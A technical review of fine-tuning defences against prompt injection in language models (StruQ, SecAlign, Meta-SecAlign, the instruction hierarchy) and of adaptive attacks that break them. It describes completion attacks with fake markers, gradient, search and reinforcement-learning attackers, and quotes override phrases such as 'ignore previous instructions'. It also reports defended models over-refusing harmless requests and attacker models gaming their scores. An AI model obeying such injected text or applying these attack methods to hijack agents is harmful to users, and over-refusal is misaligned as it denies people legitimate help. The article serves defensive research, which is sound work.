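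Each search also takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues list three ways to find strong injections: gradient-guided token search, repeated rewriting by a language model, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for successful attacks. According to Gong and colleagues, training with gradient-guided search takes more than 10,000 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. The first models fine-tuned against prompt injection were trained on attacks written in advance, which avoided this computation.

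## Fine-tuning on simulated injections, 2023–2025

Researchers proposed the first training defences against prompt injection in 2023. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called BIPIA and fine-tuned a model on its attacks. They reported that the fine-tuning stopped the attacks with little effect on the quality of the model's answers.

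Piet, Alrashed and colleagues built Jatmo by fine-tuning a base model, which has only learned to continue text, for a single task. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) explains that such a model should treat everything it reads as data because it has not learned to interpret instructions. Jatmo cut the attack success rate to below 1%, according to *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024). But every task needs its own model, so an email assistant would need one for summaries, another for replies, and so on.

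BIPIA's defence did less well when Chen and colleagues re-tested it. The three handmade attacks they tried succeeded at most 7% of the time on BIPIA's own test cases, but a variant of "ignore previous instructions" succeeded 54% of the time on Chen and colleagues' test cases. The model was also much less useful after the training. A GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model in 53.9% of cases before the training and 26.0% after. Chen and colleagues were comparing BIPIA with their own method, so the test was not neutral.

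### Separate channels for prompt and data

Chen and colleagues compare prompt injection to a trick with payphones. A payphone signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line as the caller's voice, so anyone with a toy whistle of that pitch could imitate the signal and call for free. Phone companies solved the problem by moving the signals to a separate channel. StruQ applies the same idea to language models. The application supplies the prompt and the data separately, ordinary software called the front end combines them, and a specially trained model follows only the instructions in the prompt.

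The model still receives one sequence of tokens, so the front end has to mark where the data begins. In a common text format, each part starts with three hash marks, a word such as "instruction", and a colon. An attacker can type all of these markers, so StruQ replaces them with five reserved tokens: one for the hash marks, one for the colon, and three for the words "instruction", "input", and "response".

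A filter deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of the reserved tokens. It repeats this until the text stops changing, because an attacker could write one marker inside another so that deleting the inner one leaves a complete marker. The filter also removes double hash marks, which the model sometimes accepted in place of the reserved token.

New tokens have no learned embeddings, and fine-tuning was too short to learn good ones from scratch. Chen and colleagues therefore initialized each reserved token with the embedding of the text it replaced. They suspect that BIPIA lost so much utility partly because its markers started from random embeddings.

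The filter can't catch every imitation, so training has to deal with those that get past it. An attacker can misspell a marker, change its capitalization or use a similar word. Chen and colleagues tried nine variants of the standard markers, including one that the filter catches. The variants worked in 61% to 92% of cases on an undefended Llama model, but in at most 1% on the StruQ version.

### Building injections from other samples

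StruQ's training data comes from an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset, in which each sample has an instruction p, usually some data d, and a correct response r. To simulate an attack, Chen and colleagues take the instruction p′ and data d′ of another sample and add them to the end of the first sample's data:

(p, d, r) becomes (p, d + p′ + d′, r)

For example, one sample might ask for a summary of an email, and another might ask whether dinosaurs exist. In the combined training example, the dinosaur question appears at the end of the email, and the correct response is still the summary.

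Half of the samples stay unchanged to preserve the model's usefulness. A quarter get a plain injection like this one. The last quarter get a completion attack, which adds a fake response marker, a fake answer to the user's request, a fake instruction marker and then the new instruction, so that the model seems to have finished its first task and received another. Samples without data stay unchanged in every group because there is nowhere to put an injection.

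The injected instructions are harmless and come from the same collection as the real ones, so the model can't tell from the wording which instruction to ignore and has to learn from the position. BIPIA's injected instructions came from a different source than its prompts. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model trained on them may have learned to ignore that kind of instruction rather than instructions in the data.

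The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning:

L = −log p(y_w | x)

Here x is the input with the injection, y_w is the correct response, and p is the probability the model assigns to y_w. The model predicts each token of y_w from x and the tokens before it, and L is the sum of the losses on these tokens.

Chen and colleagues also tested which simulated attacks were worth including in training. Without the front end, the strongest of six handmade attacks succeeded against an undefended model 41% of the time. Training on plain injections reduced this to 16%, training on completion attacks to 3%, and training on both to 0%. Teaching the model to reject inputs with the wrong markers raised the success rate to 70% and made the model reject some clean inputs.

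### StruQ under static and optimised attacks

For the main test, Chen and colleagues added the instruction "Print exactly Hacked!" to 208 tasks that came with data. They used handmade attacks and two that adapt to the model, TAP and GCG. In TAP, another language model repeatedly rewrites the injection. GCG is the gradient-guided token search that researchers had developed for jailbreaks. Utility is again the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge prefers to those of the older OpenAI model.

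| | Llama 7B, undefended | Llama 7B, StruQ | Mistral 7B, undefended | Mistral 7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore previous instructions" succeeds | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Completion attack with the real markers succeeds | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| TAP succeeds | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG succeeds | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |
| Utility | 67.2% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 78.7% |

No handmade attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, and utility hardly changed. GCG, an optimised attack, still worked in over half of cases, although optimised attacks take more than 100 times as much GPU time as handmade ones.

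Of the TAP injections that Chen and colleagues generated against the StruQ models, 68% were closely related to the user's original instruction, whereas the training injections came from samples picked at random. In one case, the user asked the model to execute the code in the input, and TAP inserted a line of code that prints "hacked". A model that runs this line is arguably doing what the user asked, so it can be hard to define a successful attack as well as to stop one.

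StruQ works only for applications whose developers can separate the prompt from the data. Chen and colleagues doubt that people chatting with a model would be willing to label which parts of their messages are instructions.

### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ has only two levels of trust. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed four for OpenAI's models. System messages from the application's developer have the highest privilege, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs, and the outputs of tools, such as search results. The paper compares the models of the time to an operating system that gives every program full access to the machine.

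"The Instruction Hierarchy" calls a lower-level instruction aligned if it is consistent with the instructions above it, and misaligned if it conflicts with or is unrelated to them. If the developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a user's request to speak Spanish is aligned. A command to ignore the rules and sell a car for $1 is misaligned, and so is a request to explain the Navier–Stokes equation. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones. If it can't do anything useful without the misaligned instruction, it should refuse.

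Aligned and misaligned instructions need different training data. For aligned instructions, a language model writes a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into parts. Wallace and colleagues place the parts at different levels and train the model to respond as if the whole request were in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they usually train the model to respond as if it had never seen them.

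For narrow tasks such as summarising a text, "The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) treats every instruction in the text as misaligned, meaning that the model should ignore it. To produce training responses, the researchers gave a model an extra system message telling it not to follow instructions in the text, and discarded any case where the injection still worked. They then trained the model on the remaining responses without the extra message, so that it learned to ignore such instructions without being told to.

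For web browsing, Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, rewarding it for injections that confused the undefended model. They planted these injections in search results and trained the model to give its original answers anyway. Here too they treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned, although their definition allows for aligned ones, such as a link that says to click for a basketball score.

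They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and reported robustness gains of up to 63% on the main tests. On attacks held out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser, the gains were up to 34%. The model's general capabilities were comparable to those of a model without this training, but it refused more often in two tests of over-refusal, one of which used harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks.

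Wallace and colleagues did not test attacks optimised against the defended model, which they expected to be vulnerable to powerful attacks. OpenAI later used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels, with a loss that accounts for how serious each violation is.

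### Why a rejected response helps

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traced StruQ's weakness against optimised attacks to its loss, which raises the probability of the correct response but does not directly lower the probability of the attacker's. This is enough for an image classifier with ten labels, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the wrong labels lose whatever the right one gains. A language model has far more possible outputs. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L responses of L tokens, and making one more likely may hardly affect the probability of another.

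Suppose the undefended model reads the email with the dinosaur question and assigns a log-probability of −80 to the correct summary and −30 to the answer about dinosaurs. Supervised training might raise the summary to −40, which halves the loss. But the summary's probability would still be tiny, so the increase would barely reduce the total probability of the other responses. The dinosaur answer could stay at −30, about 22,000 times as likely as the summary.

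SecAlign therefore trains on two responses to each injected input. The preferred response, y_w, answers the user's instruction, and the rejected response, y_l, answers the injected one. For the email, y_w is the summary and y_l is "No, dinosaurs are extinct." Chen and colleagues already have both responses because the injected instruction comes from another sample with its own correct response, so nobody has to write attacks or label responses.

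The simplest loss that uses both responses is log p(y_l | x) − log p(y_w | x). It has no minimum, since training can always lower it further by making the rejected response, y_l, less likely. Chen and colleagues note that models trained this way tend to overfit and produce incoherent text. Jain and colleagues had similar trouble when they lowered the probability of harmful responses.

### The DPO loss

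SecAlign avoids this problem with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for training chat models on people's preferences. Its loss is

L = −log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

The terms have the following meanings:

- x is the input with the injection.
- π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model.
- The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred response has become since training began.
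- The second logarithm measures the same change for the rejected response. It has a minus sign, so the loss falls when this response becomes less likely.
- β sets how much these changes count. Chen and colleagues use 0.1.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference, called the margin, into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reference model gives the summary −80 and the dinosaur answer −30, and training changes these to −40 and −60.

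| Response | Reference model | Trained model | Change | Change × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred (summary) | −80 | −40 | +40 | +4.0 |
| Rejected (dinosaur answer) | −30 | −60 | −30 | −3.0 |

The margin is 4.0 − (−3.0) = 7.0, and the loss is −log σ(7.0), or about 0.0009. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693.

The loss also becomes flatter as the margin grows. Its slope with respect to the margin is σ(margin) − 1, which is −0.5 at the start and about −0.0009 at a margin of 7.0. This example then affects the weights about 1/550 as much as it did at first, so the updates come mainly from examples with smaller margins. The simpler loss has the same slope everywhere, so the example would keep affecting the weights however large its margin became. A smaller β delays the flattening. With β = 0.01, the same changes would give a margin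 of 0.7 and a loss of 0.40.

The margin depends only on how much the gap between the two responses has changed. The reference model favoured the dinosaur answer by 50, and the trained model favours the summary by 20, a shift of 70. If the summary had stayed at −80 and the dinosaur answer had fallen to −100, the shift and the loss would have been the same, although the correct response would not have become more likely. The result also depends on the reference model's input, which is the injected input in SecAlign and the clean prompt in CAPO. Later researchers returned to this difference.

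Chen and colleagues compared the two losses by tracking the average log-probability of the rejected response on Llama 7B. StruQ lowered it to about −140 and SecAlign to about −300, with no effect on the preferred response.

### SecAlign's results

Chen and colleagues tested SecAlign on five models with the same "Hacked" instruction. Static attacks succeeded against the undefended models 51% to 90% of the time, against StruQ at most 4% of the time, and never against SecAlign. The researchers then ran three optimised attacks on each defended model: GCG, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and a search for one piece of text that works across many inputs. The table gives the success rate of the strongest of the three.

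| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign | Utility, undefended | Utility, StruQ | Utility, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 97% | 60% | 14% | 55.5% | 54.6% | 56.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 41% | 1% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 43% | 9% | 69.5% | 68.8% | 68.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% | 67.0% | 70.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 85.9% |

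SecAlign uses the same two types of simulated attack as StruQ, in different proportions (90% plain injections and 10% completion attacks). The large improvement against optimised attacks therefore probably comes mainly from the loss function. Preference training on Llama 7B took only two hours on four GPUs.

SecAlign also worked against injections other than "Hacked". On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it reduced the success rate of SEP's stray questions from 64.0% to 6.5% when they came at the end of the data, and from 54.7% to 11.0% when they came at the start. StruQ reached lower rates on this test, but it made the model's answers to the legitimate tasks much worse.

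This training could teach a model to skip any sentence phrased as a command, even when the user wants it edited or translated. Chen and colleagues asked both an undefended model and a SecAlign model to rewrite such sentences and checked 50 of the answers by hand. The training helped, as the SecAlign model treated the sentence as text to rewrite in 52% of cases, compared with 16% for the undefended model.

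Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by two to three points for the two models that Chen and colleagues checked. They also warned that each of their test tasks contained only one legitimate instruction, and that they did not know how the models would handle several.

### Meta-SecAlign

An agent usually has several legitimate instructions, some from the operator and some from the user. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. Afterward, the model could hardly work as an agent, completing 6.2% of user tasks on AgentDojo, down from 59.8%.

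SecAlign always puts simulated injections at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after the instructions in the system prompt. When a user asked a model trained this way to adjust a rent payment according to a file of landlord's notices, it treated the request as the attack and returned an empty answer.

Chen and colleagues put half of the plain injections at the start of the data, so that the model can no longer recognize an attack by its position. They also replaced the dataset's responses, which an old OpenAI model had written, with the undefended model's own, so that the model doesn't have to learn another model's style during training. The preferred response is that model's answer to the clean input, and the rejected response is its answer to the injected instruction alone.

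AgentDojo utility was 84.5% when the model learned from its own responses and half of the injections were moved from the end, but 15.5% with either change alone. Responses from GPT-5, a far more capable model, gave 57.7% utility and weaker security. SEP attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time with GPT-5's responses, compared with 4.0% with the model's own.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
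|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web-browsing tasks completed (WASP) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| MMLU | 86.3% | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| AgentDojo attacks succeed | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| SEP attacks succeed, any of six phrasings | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| GCG succeeds | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence of security, because the model completes almost no tasks. Meta-SecAlign's rise in AgentDojo utility also calls for caution, because the undefended model often failed to call a tool or kept repeating its calls. The training happened to fix this, for reasons that Chen and colleagues could not determine. When they applied the same method to four other models, utility stayed about level or fell slightly. The AgentDojo tests also repeated the user's request after each tool output, so Meta-SecAlign's 1.9% attack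 success rate reflects that defence as well as the training.

The method transferred well to tasks outside its training data. Its roughly 19,000 training examples were all generic instructions with no tool calls, yet the model resisted static injections in tool outputs and web pages. By contrast, the commercial model GPT-5 allowed only 0.2% of AgentDojo attacks but answered 52.6% of the harmless questions injected in the SEP benchmark. Chen and colleagues caution that commercial services may include other defences, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

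GCG succeeded against the 70B model in nearly half of the cases, and Meta-SecAlign did only slightly better than SecAlign. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GCG succeeded in 20.7% of cases after Meta-SecAlign training and 28.8% after SecAlign training. The earlier SecAlign paper had measured 0% for GCG on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The models and input formats differ, so the reason for the increase is unclear, but the low rates in the first SecAlign tests evidently did not carry over to every model. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt injection remains unsolved.

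Users can also choose the balance between security and utility. The fine-tuning leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds a correction, (α/r)BA, where B and A are small matrices, r is their rank and α is a constant. Lowering α moves the model back towards its undefended state without retraining.

### Whether this is adversarial training

The researchers describe the relationship to adversarial training in different ways. In the StruQ paper, Chen and colleagues distinguish their method from traditional adversarial training because they join two samples together instead of using gradients to find a worst-case attack. In the SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues describe StruQ's loss as following adversarial training and their own as a more effective version of it. They also set out how SecAlign departs from the min-max problem, which becomes

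min_θ E[ L(θ, 𝒜(x̂), y) ]

Here x̂ is the clean input, 𝒜 is the fixed procedure that inserts an injection, and y is the pair of responses. The objective no longer includes a maximum over attacks. StruQ and SecAlign also create every attack before training starts, so the attacks do not adapt as the weights change. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a study of attacks on these defences, classifies StruQ as adversarial training and SecAlign as preference optimisation. That distinction concerns the loss, and neither method searches for attacks.

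Both methods can reasonably be called adversarial training, because they train a model to respond correctly to attacked inputs, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014. Mądry and colleagues treated FGSM as a rough estimate of the inner maximum, and a handmade injection could count as a rougher one. Completion attacks suit this purpose because they were among the strongest handmade attacks on undefended models. The robustness also extended beyond the training attacks, since SecAlign greatly reduced GCG's success rate on small models without ever training on its optimised text.

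The main reason for leaving out the search was the computation it required. GCG takes over 30 minutes per example, so attacking about 19,000 training examples once would take roughly 9,600 GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues suggested customising the injections to the model at every step of fine-tuning once faster search methods make this possible.

The case against calling this adversarial training is stronger if the term means what Mądry and colleagues meant in 2017. Even FGSM computes a new attack from the current weights at every step, while a template stays the same as the model learns. Danskin's theorem justifies training on the worst attack for the current weights, but it gives no reason to expect that lowering the loss on a template will lower the worst-case loss. A fixed attack also lets the model learn shortcuts, such as SecAlign's tendency to ignore the last instruction, which resembles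 the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found with FGSM. The StruQ paper's term for the simulated attacks, augmentations, describes them well because it usually refers to altered copies of training data.

The browsing data for the instruction hierarchy is a middle case because Wallace and colleagues searched for attacks but trained the attacker against the undefended model. This resembles the ensemble method of Tramèr and colleagues, which helped against transferred attacks but not against white-box iterative ones. Wallace and colleagues listed "more explicit adversarial training" as future work.

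StruQ and SecAlign therefore keep the outer step of the min-max problem and replace the inner step with a fixed rule. SecAlign's improvement over StruQ shows that a better outer loss can make a model considerably more robust without any search, but it is not evidence of how the model will respond to an attacker who does search. On the 70B model, GCG succeeded in 47.1% of cases even after both of Meta-SecAlign's improvements, and later attacks designed for these models succeeded more often.

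## How adaptive attacks broke the fine-tuned models

The StruQ and SecAlign papers measured security mainly with one injected instruction, "Print exactly Hacked!", and with general-purpose attacks. In 2025, two research groups retested these defences with more varied instructions and attacks designed for each defence. Both groups hijacked the fine-tuned models far more often than the original results suggested.

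### Re-testing with varied instructions

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) downloaded the StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct and attacked them with many different injected tasks. One benchmark, OpenPromptInjection, has 4,900 pairings of a user's task with an injected one, drawn from seven language tasks such as spam detection and summarising. The other, MMLU-PI, has 1,000 pairings of multiple-choice questions. They scored each output from 0 to 1 on how well it answered the injected task, then averaged the scores.

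The three attacks were a handmade attack that combines several known tricks; GCG, a gradient-guided search; and a version of GCG adapted to these defences by imitating their reserved markers. Each cell in the table gives the score on OpenPromptInjection and then on MMLU-PI.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Combined handmade attack | GCG | GCG adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
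| StruQ | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

The fine-tuning still stopped most handmade attacks, and SecAlign resisted both versions of GCG better than StruQ did. But the SecAlign paper had reported a 0% success rate for GCG on this model. The new GCG figures are rough because Jia and colleagues had the resources to run the search on only 50 cases from the first benchmark and 25 from the second.

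Jia and colleagues also disputed the claim that the training preserves utility. The original papers had a judge compare each model's answers with those of an older, weaker OpenAI model. Two models can beat a weak opponent equally often even if one is clearly worse than the other. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with undefended Llama, the judge preferred SecAlign's answers in 36.4% of cases and StruQ's in 21.6%, where equal quality would give about 50%. On OpenPromptInjection without attacks, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.48 for SecAlign and to 0.54 for StruQ.

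OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which uses the instruction hierarchy, did badly even against the combined handmade attack. It scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the injected tasks, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 on the same kinds of task without an attack, so it did the attacker's tasks about as well as the user's.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published a much broader test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection:

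- Three rely on prompting, for example by marking some of the text with delimiters or repeating the user's request.
- Three train the model. These are StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks.
- Four are detectors that screen text for attacks.
- Two rely on a secret that the attacker is not supposed to know, such as a hidden test question.

All their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores the results, selects the most promising texts and uses them to improve the next proposals. The four kinds of attack differ in who or what does the proposing:

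- **Gradient attacks** use GCG. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable on text and used them against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacker model. In each session, the model makes five attempts, and after each one it sees the defended system's response and a score. Training then adjusts its weights to favour the sessions that scored best.
- **Search** leaves the attacker model's weights unchanged. A language model rewrites earlier attempts, a second one grades the results from 1 to 10, and a program keeps a varied pool of the best, with up to 800 attempts per case.
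- **Human attackers** took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text.

The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence. They chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, and gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the method section of the paper that proposed the defence. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attacker model can learn to raise its score without achieving anything. Against StruQ, for example, the attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target model more likely to echo it.

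The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against both StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case tested. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with a static attack and 96% with their search. The following results are for systems with no additional defence. The search figures come from 80 AgentDojo cases, and the median counts only cases in which an attack succeeded.

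| Model | Static attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Against the static attack, Meta-SecAlign looked seven times as secure as the Llama model it was built from, but the search succeeded against both almost every time. The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded in three quarters of cases. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search budget would have raised that figure.

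Most of the other defences did no better. Search succeeded more than 95% of the time against the two prompting defences tested on AgentDojo and more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors. Against the fourth detector, PIGuard, it succeeded 71% of the time.

People were the most effective attackers. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them might try a scenario and the program ran only once. But the best individual who attempted all 29 scenarios also did better than the program, succeeding in 75%.

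### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Other researchers have built attacker models specifically to test defences against prompt injection. Their usual training method is GRPO, which samples a group of K attempts and compares each reward r with the group's average:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and one attempt in ten succeeds, the success gets A = 3.0 and each failure gets about −0.33. If all ten fail, every reward equals the average, so every A is 0 and the attacker learns nothing. A strong defence can therefore stop an attacker from learning even when successful attacks exist.

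Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced a trained attacker called RL-Hammer in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, because defences such as SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy had been shown to work mostly against static attacks. RL-Hammer is trained on an undefended model as well as the defended one, so that some attempts succeed early in training. In *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues report that the strongest adaptive attacks, which include both search and reinforcement learning, succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time.

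Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, showed how much an attack's success depends on how the attacker is trained. When they trained an attacker with ordinary GRPO against the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, its average reward stayed near zero because it settled on a few similar phrasings before finding any that worked broadly. Their modified method, PISmith, keeps the attempts varied and gives rare successes more weight, and its reward rose steadily against the same model. A tester who had tried only the first attacker might have concluded that the model was secure. Yin and colleagues trained PISmith on only 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and tested it on 13 benchmarks. None of the leading defences they examined both resisted it and remained highly useful.

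AutoInject, which Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) describe in *Learning to Inject*, was less successful. It succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign in 21.9% of cases, while handmade templates failed outright. Its attacker model has only 1.5 billion parameters and makes at most 260 queries per case. A separate model compares each attempt with the best one so far, so the attacker can learn even when both attempts fail.

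That is far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues measured, but their search used a much more capable model, made up to 800 attempts and had access to the victim's full output. AutoInject requires only feedback on whether the attack worked and, optionally, on whether the user's task was completed. The two tests also used different selections of cases. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker's resources as well as on the defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), both RL-Hammer and PISmith did better against nearly every defence with the larger training budgets their developers recommend.

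The same dependence appears in tests of newer commercial models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that an attacker model succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra within ten attempts in 6.1% of cases before training against it, and in 45.0% afterward. Without further training, the same attacker succeeded in 7.3% of cases against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the same family. The researchers could not afford to train against Sol, so the 7.3% does not show how well Sol would resist an attacker trained against it.

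### Why training on templates failed

One likely cause is that the training attacks were too narrow. StruQ and SecAlign train on only two kinds of injection, a plain instruction and a fake completion, with the injected task picked at random. Most of Nasr and colleagues' successful attacks on the training-based defences imitated system-level instructions, which neither template covers. Attacks on other defences often presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, whereas a randomly chosen task usually has nothing to do with the user's request. Nasr and colleagues argue that real attacks will always differ from the training examples, because attackers can choose any goal and any wording.

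The models may also have learned superficial cues instead of how to tell instructions from data. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two unrelated, harmless questions into one prompt and counted how often each model declined to answer. These are the results for questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

| Model | Declined the first question | Declined the second question |
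|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

This is probably the same shortcut that stopped SecAlign from working as an agent, since both defences put their training injections at the end of the data. Li and colleagues found a similar effect for individual words. Adding a word common in attacks, such as "override", to a harmless prompt increased wrongful refusals by up to 50%, while adding a random technical term of similar length did not.

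This is only indirect evidence about security, because none of these prompts contained an attack. A model that relies on such cues should be easy to fool with an injection that lacks them, but Li and colleagues did not test this. In Nasr and colleagues' results, the attacker put its text before StruQ's data instead of after it, which fits this explanation. But position cannot be the whole cause, because Meta-SecAlign trains on injections at both ends of the data and the search still succeeded against it 96% of the time.

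The third suspected cause is that the training attacks were too weak, which SecPO tests most directly. When Chen and colleagues replaced the static injections with ones found by searching against the model during training, the success rates of three adaptive attacks fell by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5. The searched injections are probably more varied than the static ones as well as stronger, so variety may explain part of the drop. Changing the reference model in the loss reduced the rates by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6, which suggests that the training objective also contributed to the models' vulnerability.

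Searching for attacks during training does not guarantee robustness either. DataSentinel, one of the two defences that rely on a secret, trains its detector as a min-max problem, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case. Their attack redefined the user's task so that the model did the attacker's task, with over 80% accuracy. The detector had apparently learned to catch the kinds of attack that its own search produced, which did not include this one.

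### Comparison with the image defences of 2018

The episode resembles Athalye and colleagues' defeat of most of the image defences accepted at a leading conference. In both cases, developers had reported strong results after testing with attacks that were too weak or not adapted to the defence, and outsiders then broke the defences by applying known methods more carefully. Carlini took part in both studies. Nasr and colleagues judge that testing of language models had become worse than testing of image classifiers was a decade earlier, because many developers reused a fixed list of old attacks.

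In 2018, the only defences whose claims Athalye and colleagues could not disprove were the two that trained on adversarial examples, but in 2025 all three training-based defences failed. The difference is probably that Mądry and colleagues searched for a new attack on the current network at every training step, whereas StruQ and Meta-SecAlign used attacks prepared in advance. These two defences are more like the CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM, which resisted that attack but failed completely against PGD. Nasr and colleagues draw the same lesson, and add that even training with a proper search gives robustness only to the kinds of attack the search covers.

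The 2025 results are therefore strong evidence against training on fixed injections, but they provide much less evidence about training on injections newly searched for during training. Neither StruQ nor Meta-SecAlign searched for attacks while training the model that does the user's task. DataSentinel did search for them during training, but it is a separate detector.

The image research is also a poor guide to how well developers could check such training. PGD takes little compute and finds adversarial images more reliably than any person could, so a model's resistance to it is meaningful evidence of robustness. No program finds text attacks that reliably. The search failed in almost a third of the scenarios that people solved, so a developer who trained a model to resist it would still not know how the model would fare against people. Nasr and colleagues think prompt injection has more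 in common with ordinary computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for a particular system. They advise developers to try breaking their own defences manually and to make it easy for others to do so.

### Whether a partial defence is worth having

Willison objects that a defence which works most of the time is not a security boundary, because an attacker can keep looking for the attack it misses. His objection would apply even to a model much more robust than Meta-SecAlign, since training gives no guarantee like that of a parameterised query. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, shares this concern and advises assuming that the model can be confused.

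Training raised the median number of attempts before a successful attack on Meta-SecAlign from 14 to 37. Defenders of training can argue that this makes attacks harder, but the increase is small and hardly matters to an attacker who automates the attempts. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence that fails after a day's work on a cluster of GPUs should not count as secure in the way that encryption is.

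These numbers may understate the difficulty of a real attack. A stranger who emails an assistant normally cannot read its output and revise the message hundreds of times, and repeated attempts may attract attention. But if the model's weights are public, as they are for the StruQ and SecAlign models that Jia and colleagues downloaded, attackers can practise on their own copy. They can also practise on a different model, since Chen, Zhang and Tramèr found that some of AutoInject's attacks also work on models it had not trained on.

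The other reply is that a robust model should be one layer among several. Nasr and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign together with other defences, including MELON, which runs the agent a second time on a harmless task and checks whether it makes the same tool calls.

| System | Search succeeds | Median attempts to first success | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign alone | 96% | 37 | 73.2% |
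| With text marking (Spotlighting) | 99% | 37 | 68.0% |
| With Google's Model Armor detector | 82% | 70 | 57.7% |
| With MELON | 84% | 77 | 59.8% |
| With the PIGuard detector | 64% | 93 | 38.1% |

Some of the layers helped, but none came close to stopping the attacks, and the most effective one cut completed user tasks by almost half. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a version of GPT-5 Mini trained on the instruction hierarchy. A reinforcement-learning attacker became steadily more successful against the model, but adding a monitor that checks the model's output lowered the attacker's success rate on all three sets of test cases.

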